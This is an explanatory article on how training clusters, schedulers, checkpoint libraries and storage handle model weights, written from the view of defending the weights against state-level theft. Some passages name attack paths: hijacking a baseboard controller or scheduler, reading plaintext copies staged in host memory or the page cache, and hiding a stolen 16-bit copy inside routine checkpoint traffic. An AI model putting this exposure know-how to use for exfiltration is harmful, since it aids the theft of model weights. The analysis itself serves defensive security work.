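# How schedulers, checkpoints and storage handle model weights during training

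## What is a training cluster, and where do the weights sit in it?

A training cluster is a group of servers that work together to train one AI model. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the model predicts its training data well. RAND, a US research organisation, focused its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) on protecting the weights because they hold the result of all the computing, data and research that went into a model. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights.

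Weights are awkward to protect during training because they must stay in fast memory, normally in readable form, for the whole run. The run in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lasted about 70 days on 64 servers.

Engineers call each server a node. In the clusters used to train *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open language models, each node has two ordinary processors and eight Nvidia H200 accelerators, the chips that do the training arithmetic. Each accelerator has 141 gigabytes of its own memory, or about 1.1 terabytes across the node. The ordinary processors, their memory and the operating system make up the host, which controls the accelerators. The host has about 1.6 terabytes of memory, enough for a copy of everything its accelerators hold.

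### One training step

At the start of each training step, the host reads a batch of text from storage, converts it to numbers and copies those into accelerator memory. The data rate is low for language models. In *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training*, Andersen, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept an Nvidia H100 busy training a model of about three billion weights while reading less than 50 kibibytes a second from disk. Any heavy traffic between accelerators and storage in such a run is therefore likely to be the model's saved state.

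The accelerators then run the forward pass. Each layer of the model combines its input with its weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer, until the last layer produces a prediction. Comparing the prediction with the real text gives the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model was. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Different accelerators have processed different text, so they exchange and combine their gradients. Finally, the optimizer uses the combined gradients to update the weights, and the next step starts from the new values.

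Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient g and v for its square. At each step it sets m to β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v to β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², where β₁ and β₂ are constants slightly below 1. It then subtracts η·m/(√v + ε) from the weight, where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This formula omits a correction that matters mainly in early steps. The two averages are the optimizer state. They aren't needed to use the trained model, but a training run that lost them could not resume exactly where it stopped.

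All this takes far more memory than the weights alone. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, who built the training software for the Allen Institute for AI's open models, count 18 bytes per weight in a typical arrangement:

- 2 bytes for the compute weight, a rounded value that the forward and backward passes use
- 4 bytes for the gradient
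- 4 bytes for the main weight, a more precise value that the optimizer updates
- 8 bytes for Adam's two averages

Every weight thus sits in accelerator memory twice, once rounded and once precise. A thief could run the model from either version.

### How a model is spread over many accelerators

Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights. At 18 bytes per weight, training it would take about 7.3 terabytes of memory, enough to fill more than ninety 80-gigabyte accelerators before counting activations. Training software therefore splits the model across accelerators, which it can do in several ways.

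Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across accelerators. Each accelerator holds some of the rows or columns of a layer's weight matrices and computes a partial result, and the accelerators combine those results before going on. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that engineers commonly keep tensor parallelism within one node, where the links are fastest, because this exchange happens inside every layer.

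Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. One group of accelerators holds the first few layers, another the next few, and activations pass from stage to stage. *Parallelism Strategy Chaining for Fast Training Convergence* (2026) describes how the software also splits each batch into micro-batches, so that later stages can work on one micro-batch while earlier stages start on another.

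A mixture-of-experts model can be split across accelerators in one more way. Its layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different accelerators and sends each piece of text to the accelerators that hold the experts it needs.

A data-parallel replica is a group of accelerators that together hold one working copy of the model. Large runs have many replicas, each processing its own part of the batch. The replicas all apply the same combined gradient, so their weights stay identical from step to step.

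*MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for modelling training systems, gives Llama 3's layout as 2,048 nodes of eight accelerators, with tensor parallelism across the eight accelerators of a node and a pipeline of 16 stages. Each node therefore holds about a sixteenth of the model, 16 nodes hold one complete copy, and the cluster has room for 128 copies.

The newer A.X K2 run used no tensor parallelism. Its 512 accelerators each had more memory than those in the previous run, so its engineers could halve the pipeline from 16 stages to 8. They spread each stage's experts over eight accelerators. Eight nodes are enough for a complete copy of that model's weights. If accelerator memory keeps growing faster than models do, an attacker will have to break into fewer machines to collect one.

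Many runs, including A.X K2, use a distributed optimizer, which divides the optimizer state among the replicas. Tao and colleagues' version divides the main weights too, and memory per weight falls from 18 bytes to 6 + 12/D bytes, where D is the number of replicas. With 128 replicas, that is about 6.1 bytes. Each replica still has a full set of compute weights, but the replicas together hold roughly one copy of the precise main weights.

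Fully sharded data parallelism divides the compute weights as well. Each accelerator permanently keeps only a shard, its own slice of the weights, gradients and optimizer state. *Chopper* (2025) describes the sequence. Just before a layer runs, every accelerator collects the missing slices from the others to assemble the full layer. It runs the layer, then deletes the slices it collected. During the backward pass, it collects them again, computes the gradients and deletes them again. The accelerators then add up their gradients, each keeping the part that matches its shard, and each updates its own slice of the weights.

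Full sharding saves memory because no accelerator stores a complete model. But every accelerator in the group assembles every layer, one after another, during each step. If a run uses full sharding without also splitting the model into pipeline stages or tensor slices, an attacker on a single node could collect the entire model within one step. In a layout like Llama 3's, training itself brings only a sixteenth of the model to any one node.

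Engineers choose between these methods for speed. Full sharding gathers the weights again for every micro-batch, including those of experts that few pieces of text will use, whereas ordinary replicas synchronise once per step. Tao and colleagues therefore stopped using full sharding for their mixture-of-experts training. They still use it for their dense models, in which every weight is used for every piece of text.

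### The machinery around the accelerators

So far the weights have stayed in accelerator memory and the links between accelerators, but they also have to be saved elsewhere because hardware fails. Failures in the largest data centres come daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed node can halt a run that takes weeks, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July as SP 800-239. A run therefore regularly writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, optimizer state and progress counters from which it can resume. The draft divides an AI data centre into four zones, which can also be used to trace where the weights go.

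| Zone | What is in it | Where the weights are |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Nodes, accelerators, fast networks, training software | In accelerator memory throughout the run; in host memory while software saves or loads a checkpoint |
| Storage | Local disks, distributed filesystems, object stores | In checkpoints |
| Access | Logins for users and administrators, data-transfer nodes, gateways to the outside | Nowhere, unless someone moves a checkpoint through it |
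| Management | Job scheduling, node configuration, user identities, logging, monitoring | Nowhere, but its software controls the machines that hold them |

During a training run, the host sends data to the accelerators and starts their computations. The scheduler picks the nodes for a job and starts the training program on each of them. Guo and Tomlinson write that Slurm is the common choice in clusters built like supercomputers and that Kubernetes is increasingly common elsewhere. Meta used its own scheduler, MAST, for Llama 3. The checkpoint library, which is part of the training program, gathers the shards from the accelerators and writes them in a form that a later run can load.

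Storage keeps the result, and it can be a distributed filesystem or an object store. A distributed filesystem such as Meta's Tectonic spreads files over many servers and presents them to every node as one set. An object store has no files or folders and does little more than save an object under a name and return it when given that name.

*K2-Horizon* shows these parts working together. The training program writes a checkpoint to the cluster's filesystem about every 250 steps, and a scheduled job copies finished checkpoints to Amazon's S3 object store for safekeeping. When something fails, the software relaunches the run from the latest valid checkpoint. A separate monitor tracks the loss and can automatically return the run to an earlier checkpoint. This is sensible engineering, and it means that automatic processes routinely copy, move and reload the complete model.

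The zones are less separate than the table makes them look. A scheduler belongs to the management zone, for example, but its purpose is to start programs in the computing zone.

### The attacker, and what a run has to trust

The attacker to plan for is a state intelligence service that has made these weights a top priority. RAND defines five security levels, the highest of which, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such an operation as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. A service like this has zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's makers have not fixed because they do not know about them. RAND cites a median of five years between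 an exploit developer's discovery of a zero-day and its discovery by an outsider. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence may stop an attacker with 2 zero-days but fail against one with 50. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how much protection would be enough, with opinions that ranged from the view that RAND's level 3 measures would already hold against everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder an attacker of this class.

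An attacker can expose the weights through a flaw in any component with enough control over a node, not just in the program that uses them. The standard term is NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, which covers all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a system's security policy. The trusted code base is slightly narrower and covers all the software and firmware in which one flaw could expose the weights. A component is "trusted" if security depends on it, whether or not it deserves the trust.

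The baseboard management controller is a small separate computer on a server's motherboard that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. It plays no part in training and never uses the weights. But Guo and Tomlinson explain that it works independently of the host's operating system and can change startup settings, install firmware and control how the machine boots. An attacker who takes it over could restart a node with altered software, wait for the run to resume from its last checkpoint, and read the weights as they load. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) also counts network cards, switches and their firmware as part of the trusted base, and warns that a break-in at the management level can spread across a whole cluster.

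The important difference between trusted components is their power over the weights, which a simple count would miss. Some can read the weights in plaintext, some handle them only as ciphertext, and some decide what code runs where.

The training program needs the weights in plaintext to compute with them. On an ordinary node, the host's operating system can also read them, because it controls the driver that programs use to access the accelerators.

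If a storage server receives only encrypted checkpoints and never the key, a flaw in that server alone cannot expose the weights. A thief who copied its disks would get only ciphertext, which cannot be run as a model. The server could still lose a checkpoint, return an old one in place of the latest, or reveal to an observer how large the checkpoints are and when they arrive.

A scheduler decides what code runs where, even though it may never open a checkpoint. On an ordinary cluster, someone who controls the scheduler can start their own program on a node that holds the weights, and the program can read them if it has sufficient rights on the host. The scheduler also picks which job runs next, which can matter because, as Guo and Tomlinson point out, the next job may find remnants of the previous job's data if nothing properly clears the accelerator's memory.

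Someone who controls the code running on a node can therefore usually read the plaintext weights. Attestation is one way to prevent this. The hardware issues a signed report of which software is running, and a separate service releases the decryption key only if the report matches approved software. An attacker who hijacked the scheduler could still start any program on a node, but an unapproved program would not get the key.

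## How large is the saved state, and how often must it be written?

A checkpoint is smaller than the training state in accelerator memory, which takes 18 bytes per weight. Four of those bytes hold the gradient, which the software can leave out if it saves just after an optimizer update, because the next step computes a new one. Another 2 hold the compute weight, which the software can recreate by rounding the main weight. The remaining 12 bytes hold the main weight and Adam's two averages, at 4 bytes each. Some software also saves the compute weight, which brings the total to 14 bytes. *FastPersist* (Wang, Ruwase and colleagues, 2024), which describes a Microsoft system for faster saving, uses 14 as a rule of thumb. The step counter, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the training data add almost nothing.

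At 12 bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights has a checkpoint of 840 gigabytes (GB), and the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, has one of 4.86 terabytes (TB). The number of accelerators doesn't affect this size, since only one replica has to write.

A figure of 782 GB for a 70-billion-weight model is also common. NVIDIA gives it in a post about compressing checkpoints and notes that the unit is really the binary gigabyte (GiB), which is about 7% larger than the decimal one, so the figure equals 840 GB. The two totals agree partly by luck, because NVIDIA's 12 bytes per weight have a different make-up: a 16-bit weight, a 16-bit gradient and two 32-bit averages, with no main weight.

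Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports measurements from the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-weight model, on a cluster that ran Lablup's scheduling software in late 2025. Each save sent about 1,295 GB to storage, or 12.7 bytes per weight.

### Smaller optimizers, same weights

Storing each of Adam's two averages in 16 bits instead of 32 reduces the checkpoint to 8 bytes per weight, and storing each in 8 bits reduces it to 6. Andersen and colleagues measured an 18 GiB checkpoint for their three-billion-weight model, which is also about 6 bytes per weight. That size would be consistent with a 16-bit weight, two 16-bit averages and no 32-bit main weight.

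Muon, a newer optimizer, also saves space by keeping only one running average of the gradient. It treats a layer's weights as a matrix and orthogonalises the average before each update, which evens out the size of the change in different directions. With a 32-bit main weight and a 32-bit average, Muon needs 8 bytes per weight. Real runs save slightly less because engineers usually use Adam for some parts of the model, such as the table that turns words into numbers.

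| What the checkpoint holds | Bytes per weight | 70 billion weights | 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights only | 2 | 140 GB | 0.81 TB |
| Main weights, two 8-bit averages | 6 | 420 GB | 2.43 TB |
| Main weights, two 16-bit averages | 8 | 560 GB | 3.24 TB |
| Main weights, one 32-bit average (Muon) | 8 | 560 GB | 3.24 TB |
| Main weights, two 32-bit averages (Adam) | 12 | 840 GB | 4.86 TB |
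| The same, plus 16-bit compute weights | 14 | 980 GB | 5.67 TB |

None of these savings shrinks the 16-bit weights in the top row, which are what a thief wants. A thief would need to keep only those 810 GB from a 4.86 TB checkpoint, and could compress them further. NVIDIA's lossless compressor shrank 16-bit weights by a factor of almost 1.5, but whole checkpoints by only 1.18, because the 32-bit averages look nearly random. Compressed by almost 1.5, the weights would take up about 550 GB, a ninth of the original file.

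### How often do runs fail?

Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run is the most quoted record of training failures. It used up to 16,384 accelerators and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Some sources, including *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), give a figure of 2.78 hours, which matches a count of 466 interruptions that includes 47 planned ones, such as firmware upgrades. The 3.1-hour figure is better for deciding how often to save, since operators can save just before a planned stop.

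*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Meta, reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 accelerators. Llama 3's rate works out at about 3.8. Failures of the accelerators' memory replaced faulty GPU computation as the leading cause at Meta after engineers became better at isolating bad chips.

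Wan and colleagues describe ByteRobust, the system that ByteDance uses to detect failures and restart runs. Their largest table covers incidents in 778,135 jobs over three months, but those jobs were of all sizes, so it gives no mean time between failures. The causes were varied. Errors from the accelerator software made up 36% of incidents, deliberate restarts to change code or data made up 17%, and jobs that hung without an error message made up 10%. Two production runs on 9,600 accelerators each are more useful here. Excluding manual restarts, one had 155 incidents in three months, and the other, a mixture-of-experts model with much more custom code, had 94 in one month.

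| Run | Accelerators | Unplanned stops | Mean time between them | Per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 3.1 hours | 3.8 |
| Later Meta job (2026) | about 32,000 | 678 | about 2.6 hours | 2.3 |
| ByteDance, dense model (2025) | 9,600 | 155 in three months | about 14 hours | 1.4 |
| ByteDance, mixture of experts (2025) | 9,600 | 94 in one month | about 8 hours | 2.6 |
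| Solar Open (2025) | 480 | 23 in 1,294 hours | 56 hours | 7.1 |

Most values in the last two columns come from simple division, and they are not directly comparable. Lablup's 23 stops include some that operators started themselves, and its accelerators were a new model with immature software. ByteDance counted incidents that its system resolved, whether or not each would have stopped the job. Still, the rates per server differ by a factor of about five at most, while job size varies by a factor of more than sixty, so size explains most of the difference in mean time. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements in which mean time between failures fell in proportion to the number of accelerators in jobs with more than 32.

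Extrapolating failure rates to larger jobs is risky. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a job on 100,000 accelerators would fail about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues give an interval of 18 minutes, which they call an estimate in one place and production data in another. Either interval would mean dozens of failures a day.

The failure rate can also change a lot during a run. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Apertus, an open Swiss model with 70 billion weights, on up to 4,096 accelerators. The paper gives no failure count, but it reports that a Linux kernel flaw, which the accelerator driver could trigger, frequently crashed nodes in the early weeks. A separate fault in a compiler library made a large job almost certain to crash at startup. Engineers fixed both problems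 by patching the software, so a saving schedule chosen in the first week would have saved too often by the second month.

### The Young–Daly interval

The interval between saves has to balance the time spent saving against the work lost in each failure. The usual way to choose it is with a formula that John Young published in 1974 and John Daly refined in 2006.

Let T be the training time between saves, δ the time for which each save stops training, and M the mean time between failures. A run pauses for δ in every interval T, so saving costs a fraction δ/T of its time. A failure is equally likely at any point in an interval, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, T/2. This happens once every M, at a cost of T/(2M). The total is

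lost fraction = δ/T + T/(2M).

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −δ/T² + 1/(2M), to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2δM).

At this interval the two costs are equal, and together they come to √(2δ/M).

Llama 3's training run had a mean time between failures of about 3 hours, or 10,800 seconds. At that rate, if each save stops training for 30 seconds, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 30 × 10,800) ≈ 805 seconds, about 13 minutes, and the run loses 7.5% of its time. If the pause is only 1 second, the best interval is about 2.5 minutes and the loss is 1.4%.

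The pause can be much shorter than the write, because software can copy the state to host memory and let training continue while it writes the copy to storage. Andersen and colleagues used this method to cut the pause for their three-billion-weight model from 28.6 seconds to 8.4. But each write must still finish before the next one starts. Writing 4.86 TB every 2.5 minutes requires storage to sustain about 33 GB per second. At the 5 GB per second that NVIDIA treats as typical of shared storage, the write would take 16 minutes, so saving every 2.5 minutes would be impossible however short the pause.

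The formula leaves out restart time. If each restart takes R, the run loses a further R/M, but that term doesn't contain T, so the best interval stays the same. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the training of the trillion-weight model Ling-1T, derives an equivalent formula using the number of failures per day and settles on a save every 48 minutes. A 48-second pause per save and one failure a day would give that interval.

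Restarts can easily cost more than saves and repeated work combined. With a failure every 3 hours, a 10-minute restart costs 5.6% of the run, four times the 1.4% above. Lablup measured an average of 33 minutes just to load the checkpoint and data. For jobs in which restarts dominate, *SPARe* gives a different formula, which maximises the share of time that the system is available:

T = δ + √(δ² + 2δ(M + R)).

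With a 30-second pause, a 10-minute restart and a failure every 3 hours, this gives 14.3 minutes instead of 13.4, a difference that hardly matters. With a failure every 18 minutes, it gives 5.8 minutes instead of 4.2.

Real failures also don't arrive as evenly as the derivation assumes. Lablup found a cluster of stops just after saves, when operators had chosen to end the job, and unexpected failures late in the interval. It therefore treats the formula as a reference point. That seems right, because the loss rises fairly slowly as the interval grows past the optimum. Doubling the best interval raises the loss by only a quarter, and tripling it raises the loss by two thirds. During most of Solar Open's training, saves came every 134 minutes when the best interval was about 45, and the total loss was 2.2% instead of a possible 1.3%.

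The Apertus team used the formula to set its checkpoint interval at 250 steps, or about 24 minutes at the speed and batch size of its tests on 4,096 accelerators.

### What this means for storage

The formula gives both the number of writes and the time lost. The table applies it to a 4.86 TB checkpoint with a failure every 3 hours.

| Pause per save | Best interval | Time lost | Saves per day | Data saved per day |
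|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 13 minutes | 7.5% | 107 | 0.5 petabytes |
| 1 second | 2.5 minutes | 1.4% | 588 | 2.9 petabytes |
| 0.02 seconds | 21 seconds | 0.2% | 4,158 | 20 petabytes |

Saving at every step, as in the last row, can be practical. In tests on models of 70 and 256 billion weights, ByteRobust did so and paused training for 0.01 to 0.04 seconds per save. It sends the copies to the memory and local disks of the training nodes, since no shared storage could reasonably take 20 petabytes a day.

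Shortening the pause for each save makes it sensible to save the weights more often. Cutting the pause from 30 seconds to 1 second multiplies the daily writes by more than five. A stolen set of 16-bit weights, at 0.81 TB, would be less than 0.2% of the daily writes in the top row and about 0.03% in the middle one, so an alarm based only on total traffic between nodes and storage would probably miss the theft.

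An operator could write less often by accepting a larger loss. With a 1-second pause, saving every 13 minutes instead of every 2.5 would raise the loss from 1.4% to 3.9%. Saving every half hour would raise it to 8.4%, and saving every hour to nearly 17%. On a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, few companies would accept a loss of nearly 17% to reduce storage traffic. More reliable hardware is a better option because it reduces both the number of writes and the loss. If failures happened a quarter as often, the best interval would double and the loss would halve.

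A training job can also reduce storage traffic if it doesn't rely on storage to recover from every failure. In Salpekar and colleagues' system, the accelerators write to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, even though failures occur every 18 minutes. A failed replica fetches the current state from a healthy one, so the stored checkpoint is needed only to restart the whole job.

A run can delete each checkpoint soon after the next is complete, but the Solar Open run apparently kept most of its checkpoints. It saved 523 times in 55 days, writing about 680 TB in total, and the data on its storage system grew by about 510 TB.

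### Reasons to save besides crashes

Training can go wrong without stopping. The loss may jump and fail to recover, or a faulty chip may produce wrong numbers without reporting an error. At Meta, 32 consecutive weights out of 2 trillion once jumped by more than ten million, and engineers had to use the weights' position in the model to trace the faulty server. Tracking down such faults took Meta from several hours to several days. By then the latest checkpoint may contain the damage, so engineers need older ones to go back to. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance's engineers may also go back after changing the training code, repeating a few steps from an earlier point to check that the new code reproduces the old loss exactly.

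Researchers also save checkpoints to test whether the model is improving, often on other machines. Testing requires the 16-bit weights but not the optimizer state, so an evaluation copy is the smallest kind of checkpoint and also the most useful to a thief.

Training also passes through stages. Wan and colleagues list as many as five for pretraining alone, from a small warm-up run to a final phase on selected data. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, and may run on different machines with different software. Wang and colleagues add distillation, in which a large model helps to train a smaller one. Meta built its final pretrained Llama 3 model by averaging several checkpoints from the end of the run, so it had to keep those checkpoints instead of overwriting each one with the next.

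Finally, the scheduler may stop a job that is running normally, either because its time limit has run out or because a more important job needs the nodes (preemption). On the Apertus run, Slurm warned the training program shortly before the time limit, the program wrote a last checkpoint, and the next job in the queue continued from it. *FailBench* (2026) mentions systems that save in the same way when preemption is imminent. Such saves need advance warning but no regular schedule.

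Only crash recovery requires a save every few minutes, and it needs only the newest complete checkpoint. Rollback needs a few older ones, perhaps hours or days apart. Evaluation and post-training need copies that leave the training job, but only rarely, and at times people can choose and approve in advance.

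## What happens to the weights when a checkpoint is written and read back?

To save a checkpoint, the training software copies the weights and optimizer state from accelerator memory to host memory, then writes them to files. A readable copy often stays in host memory for much longer than the save pauses training. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, saves checkpoints with a library called Distributed Checkpoint (DCP), which ByteDance also used as the base for its own system.

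A training job normally runs one host process per accelerator. Each process controls its accelerator and can read the shard in that accelerator's memory, and every process takes part in a save.

### How PyTorch writes a checkpoint

Planning comes first, according to PyTorch's documentation, *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022). Each process lists the tensors it holds, which are arrays of numbers such as one layer's weight matrix. The list gives each tensor's name, its full shape and the part that the process has. One process, the coordinator, collects the lists, assigns any tensor that several processes share to one of them, and sends the final plans back. Pasqualin, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Optimizing Checkpointing Efficiency with PyTorch DCP* that the processes exchange only these descriptions at this stage, not the tensors' contents. The coordinator still receives the names and shapes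 of every layer, which reveal much of the model's architecture.

Next, each process copies its tensors into host memory and writes them to a file. The standard file writer, in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.checkpoint.filesystem*, copies only about 10 megabytes from the accelerator ahead of what it is writing. But in version 2.7, it also keeps a reference to every tensor it has copied until the file is complete, so Python can't free the memory. By the end of the write, the process holds nearly its whole share of the checkpoint as plaintext in host memory. The writer uses those references only when it writes a different file format, so this exposure looks unintended.

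The writer serializes each tensor, turning it into a sequence of bytes, before putting it in the file. An experimental hook lets other code transform those bytes before the write, and could be used to encrypt them. By default, each process writes one file and then has the operating system force the data onto permanent storage. The operating system usually keeps another plaintext copy in its page cache, the memory it uses to buffer files, and this copy can remain after the write until something else needs the space. Direct I/O avoids the cache by sending data straight from the program's memory to storage. Gossman, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns*, measured writes up to 4.8 times faster with direct I/O, so avoiding the cached copy can also save time.

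In the last step, the coordinator commits the checkpoint by writing a metadata file that lists the file and position of each piece of each tensor. It writes this metadata under a temporary name and renames it only when it is complete. If the job crashes before the rename, it can't resume from the data files because the metadata file isn't in place. The data files still contain plaintext weights, so abandoned saves need the same protection as finished ones.

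### Saving while training continues

In a synchronous save, training waits for all these steps. In an asynchronous save, training waits only for the copy into host memory, called staging. It then continues while another thread or process writes that copy to storage, which is called persistence.

Pasqualin and colleagues tested both methods on 64 accelerators training a model with 8 billion weights. A synchronous save took nearly 50 seconds. An asynchronous save paused training for less than half a second, then slowed it by about 2.2 seconds over the next ten steps, because Python runs only one thread of a process at a time. Their prototype reduced the total delay to less than half a second with two changes. It copied the weights during the next forward and backward passes, which is safe if the copy finishes before the next optimizer update, because only the optimizer changes the weights.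 It also moved the writing into a separate process, so that it no longer competed with training.

The most useful figures for security come from a joint Google and PyTorch post about training the largest Llama 3 model on 432 accelerators. Each row in the table adds an improvement to the row above.

| Method | Training stops for | Save finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous saving to an object store | 18.5 s | about 126 s |
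| Reusing the plan from the first save | 5.5 s | about 135 s |
| Separate writing process, pinned memory | 1.5 s | about 135 s |
| Writing to each node's own storage | 2.3 s | about 47 s |

Pinned memory is host memory that the operating system may not move or swap to disk, so the accelerator can copy into it directly. The first two improvements cut the pause by a factor of twelve, but the host still held a staged copy for more than two minutes per save. With Llama 3's failure rate and a 1.5-second pause, the Young–Daly formula gives a best interval between checkpoints of about three minutes. At that interval, the host would be writing out a plaintext copy about three quarters of the time.

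Faster writing shortens that period. Wright, Vadakkanchery and colleagues (2025), in *6x faster Async Checkpointing in PyTorch, using Cached Plans, no GIL contention*, cut the background phase from about 436 seconds to 67 for a 70-billion-weight model on 1,856 accelerators. But finishing the write doesn't necessarily clear the memory, because PyTorch's default staging code keeps its buffers for the next save and releases them only when the program closes the stager. The last checkpoint's contents probably stay in those buffers until the next one overwrites them.

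Asynchronous saving also gives more processes access to the weights. The separate writing process shares the staging memory with the training process, and the saver in NVIDIA's *Async Checkpointing* starts more child processes to write files in parallel. If the job starts a new save before the last one finishes, host memory must hold another complete copy. Andersen and colleagues made their training loop wait in that case, because unfinished copies could otherwise pile up until memory ran out.

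The added risk from staging a copy of the weights in host memory depends on the node's other protections. An attacker who controls an ordinary node's operating system gains little from the copy. The copy adds more risk when a flaw exposes only host memory, and it would leave the weights exposed if only the accelerator were protected.

### Many files and many small writes

A checkpoint usually consists of many files. Gossman and colleagues trained a three-billion-weight model on four accelerators with DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training library, and each checkpoint contained 132 files totaling 42 GB. That is 14 bytes per weight, the same as the rule of thumb in *FastPersist*. The files range from a few megabytes to several gigabytes because the software writes each part of the model or optimizer state to its own file. TorchSnapshot, an earlier PyTorch library, also splits large tensors into pieces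 of up to 512 MB, each in a separate file.

Processes that write separate files don't have to coordinate, but the filesystem has to create and track every file. PyTorch writes one file per process, a more moderate layout that would still produce at least 16,384 files per checkpoint on a cluster the size of Llama 3's.

Gossman and colleagues found that combining large, uniform blocks of data into fewer files raised throughput by up to 34%. The number of files mattered much less with the irregular tensor sizes of real models, because the many small pieces inside the files had already halved the speed. Their simple writer, which reused its buffers and submitted requests in batches, wrote up to 3.9 times as fast as the better of two existing checkpoint libraries. But it did less work than a full library does, and the tests used at most 16 accelerators.

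The file layout also affects how much of the model a single wrong file permission exposes. The error exposes one shard if each process writes its own file, but the whole model if the weights are in one combined file. The difference may be small, because separate files usually sit in one directory with the same permissions.

### Loading under a different split

A checkpoint saved by 2,400 processes may have to be loaded by 4,800, or by four, and adapting it to the new split is called resharding. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes ByteDance's system for resharding. Over six months, the company's jobs resharded checkpoints 1,870 times to resume pretraining, 13,080 times to move a model to another training stage and 19,844 times to evaluate one. About 95% of these loads were therefore for a different job from the one that had written the checkpoint.

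ByteDance previously used separate jobs to rearrange checkpoints. Each job downloaded a checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the result. On average, this took about ten minutes when the checkpoint was needed for an evaluation and half an hour when it was needed to resume training. Each result fitted only one split, so new copies accumulated in storage.

ByteCheckpoint and PyTorch's library both reshard while loading. They can because the metadata gives each piece's position in the complete tensor, regardless of which accelerator held it. Suppose four processes each saved 3,000 rows of a 12,000-row matrix, and three processes now need 4,000 rows each. The second needs rows 4,001 to 8,000, so it looks in the metadata and reads the last 2,000 rows of the second file and the first 2,000 of the third.

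A distributed optimizer may flatten its tensors into one long list and cut it into equal lengths, so some shards start or end in the middle of a row. When Wan and colleagues tested PyTorch's fully sharded training, it handled such shards by having the accelerators reassemble every tensor before saving. ByteCheckpoint instead represents each such shard as several small rectangles. For a 13-billion-weight model on 32 accelerators, this cut the processing time from 4.1 seconds to 0.2, and no accelerator had to assemble a complete tensor for the save.

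The table gives measured times in seconds. "Reshard" means loading onto a different number of accelerators, and Megatron is NVIDIA's training library.

| Model and accelerators | Checkpoint software | Pause | Save | Load | Reshard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, 128 | PyTorch | 61.4 | 236 | 106 | 91 |
| 4 billion weights, 128 | ByteCheckpoint | 0.4 | 24 | 12 | 14 |
| 70 billion weights, 4,800 | Megatron | 4.7 | 76 | 124 | 65 |
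| 70 billion weights, 4,800 | ByteCheckpoint | 0.4 | 9 | 64 | 54 |
| 405 billion weights, 8,960 | ByteCheckpoint | 0.6 | 51 | 129 | not given |

The comparisons cover only the model and optimizer state. Including the position in the training data can slow resharding a lot. With it included, resharding the 70-billion-weight model from 2,400 accelerators to 4,800 took 401 seconds instead of 62. The rival software also had to use storage code that the ByteDance team had added to it. PyTorch's library has since gained some of the same improvements, including reuse of the save plan, which doesn't change within a session and took 62 seconds to compute for the 405-billion-weight model.

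Resharding during the load is clearly more secure than the old method because it eliminates a class of jobs that handled plaintext weights and the extra copies they stored. But it requires broad read access, since a process may need pieces of files that many other processes wrote. If each node could read only its own files, a run couldn't resume on a different set of nodes.

### Who reads the files when a run resumes

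In PyTorch, each process first allocates memory for its shard and reads the metadata. It then works out which pieces it needs and reads only those into the allocated memory. The data passes through host memory again, usually in plaintext. On the 432-accelerator cluster, loading took 94 seconds from the object store and 80 seconds from the nodes' own storage.

Data-parallel replicas all need the same weights, so if every process reads its shard from storage, a run with 128 replicas reads the model 128 times. ByteCheckpoint divides the reading among the replicas. Each process downloads a different portion into shared host memory, copies it to its accelerator and sends it over the accelerators' own network to the others that need it. The software overlaps these steps, so one piece can move between accelerators while the next is arriving from storage.

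Checkpoints on the nodes' own drives require a similar exchange, because a replacement node has no local copy and a healthy replica has to send it the missing state. In both cases an accelerator can receive its shard without its host reading it from storage. A security team could therefore let only one replica read checkpoints and have it send the weights to the others, which would reduce the number of hosts with access to storage from thousands to perhaps a few dozen. Loading would probably be slower, since fewer machines would share the reading.

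### When loading a file can run code

PyTorch's default format uses pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects, and these can include function calls. Loading such a file can therefore run code that someone has placed in it, as Andersen and colleagues warn.

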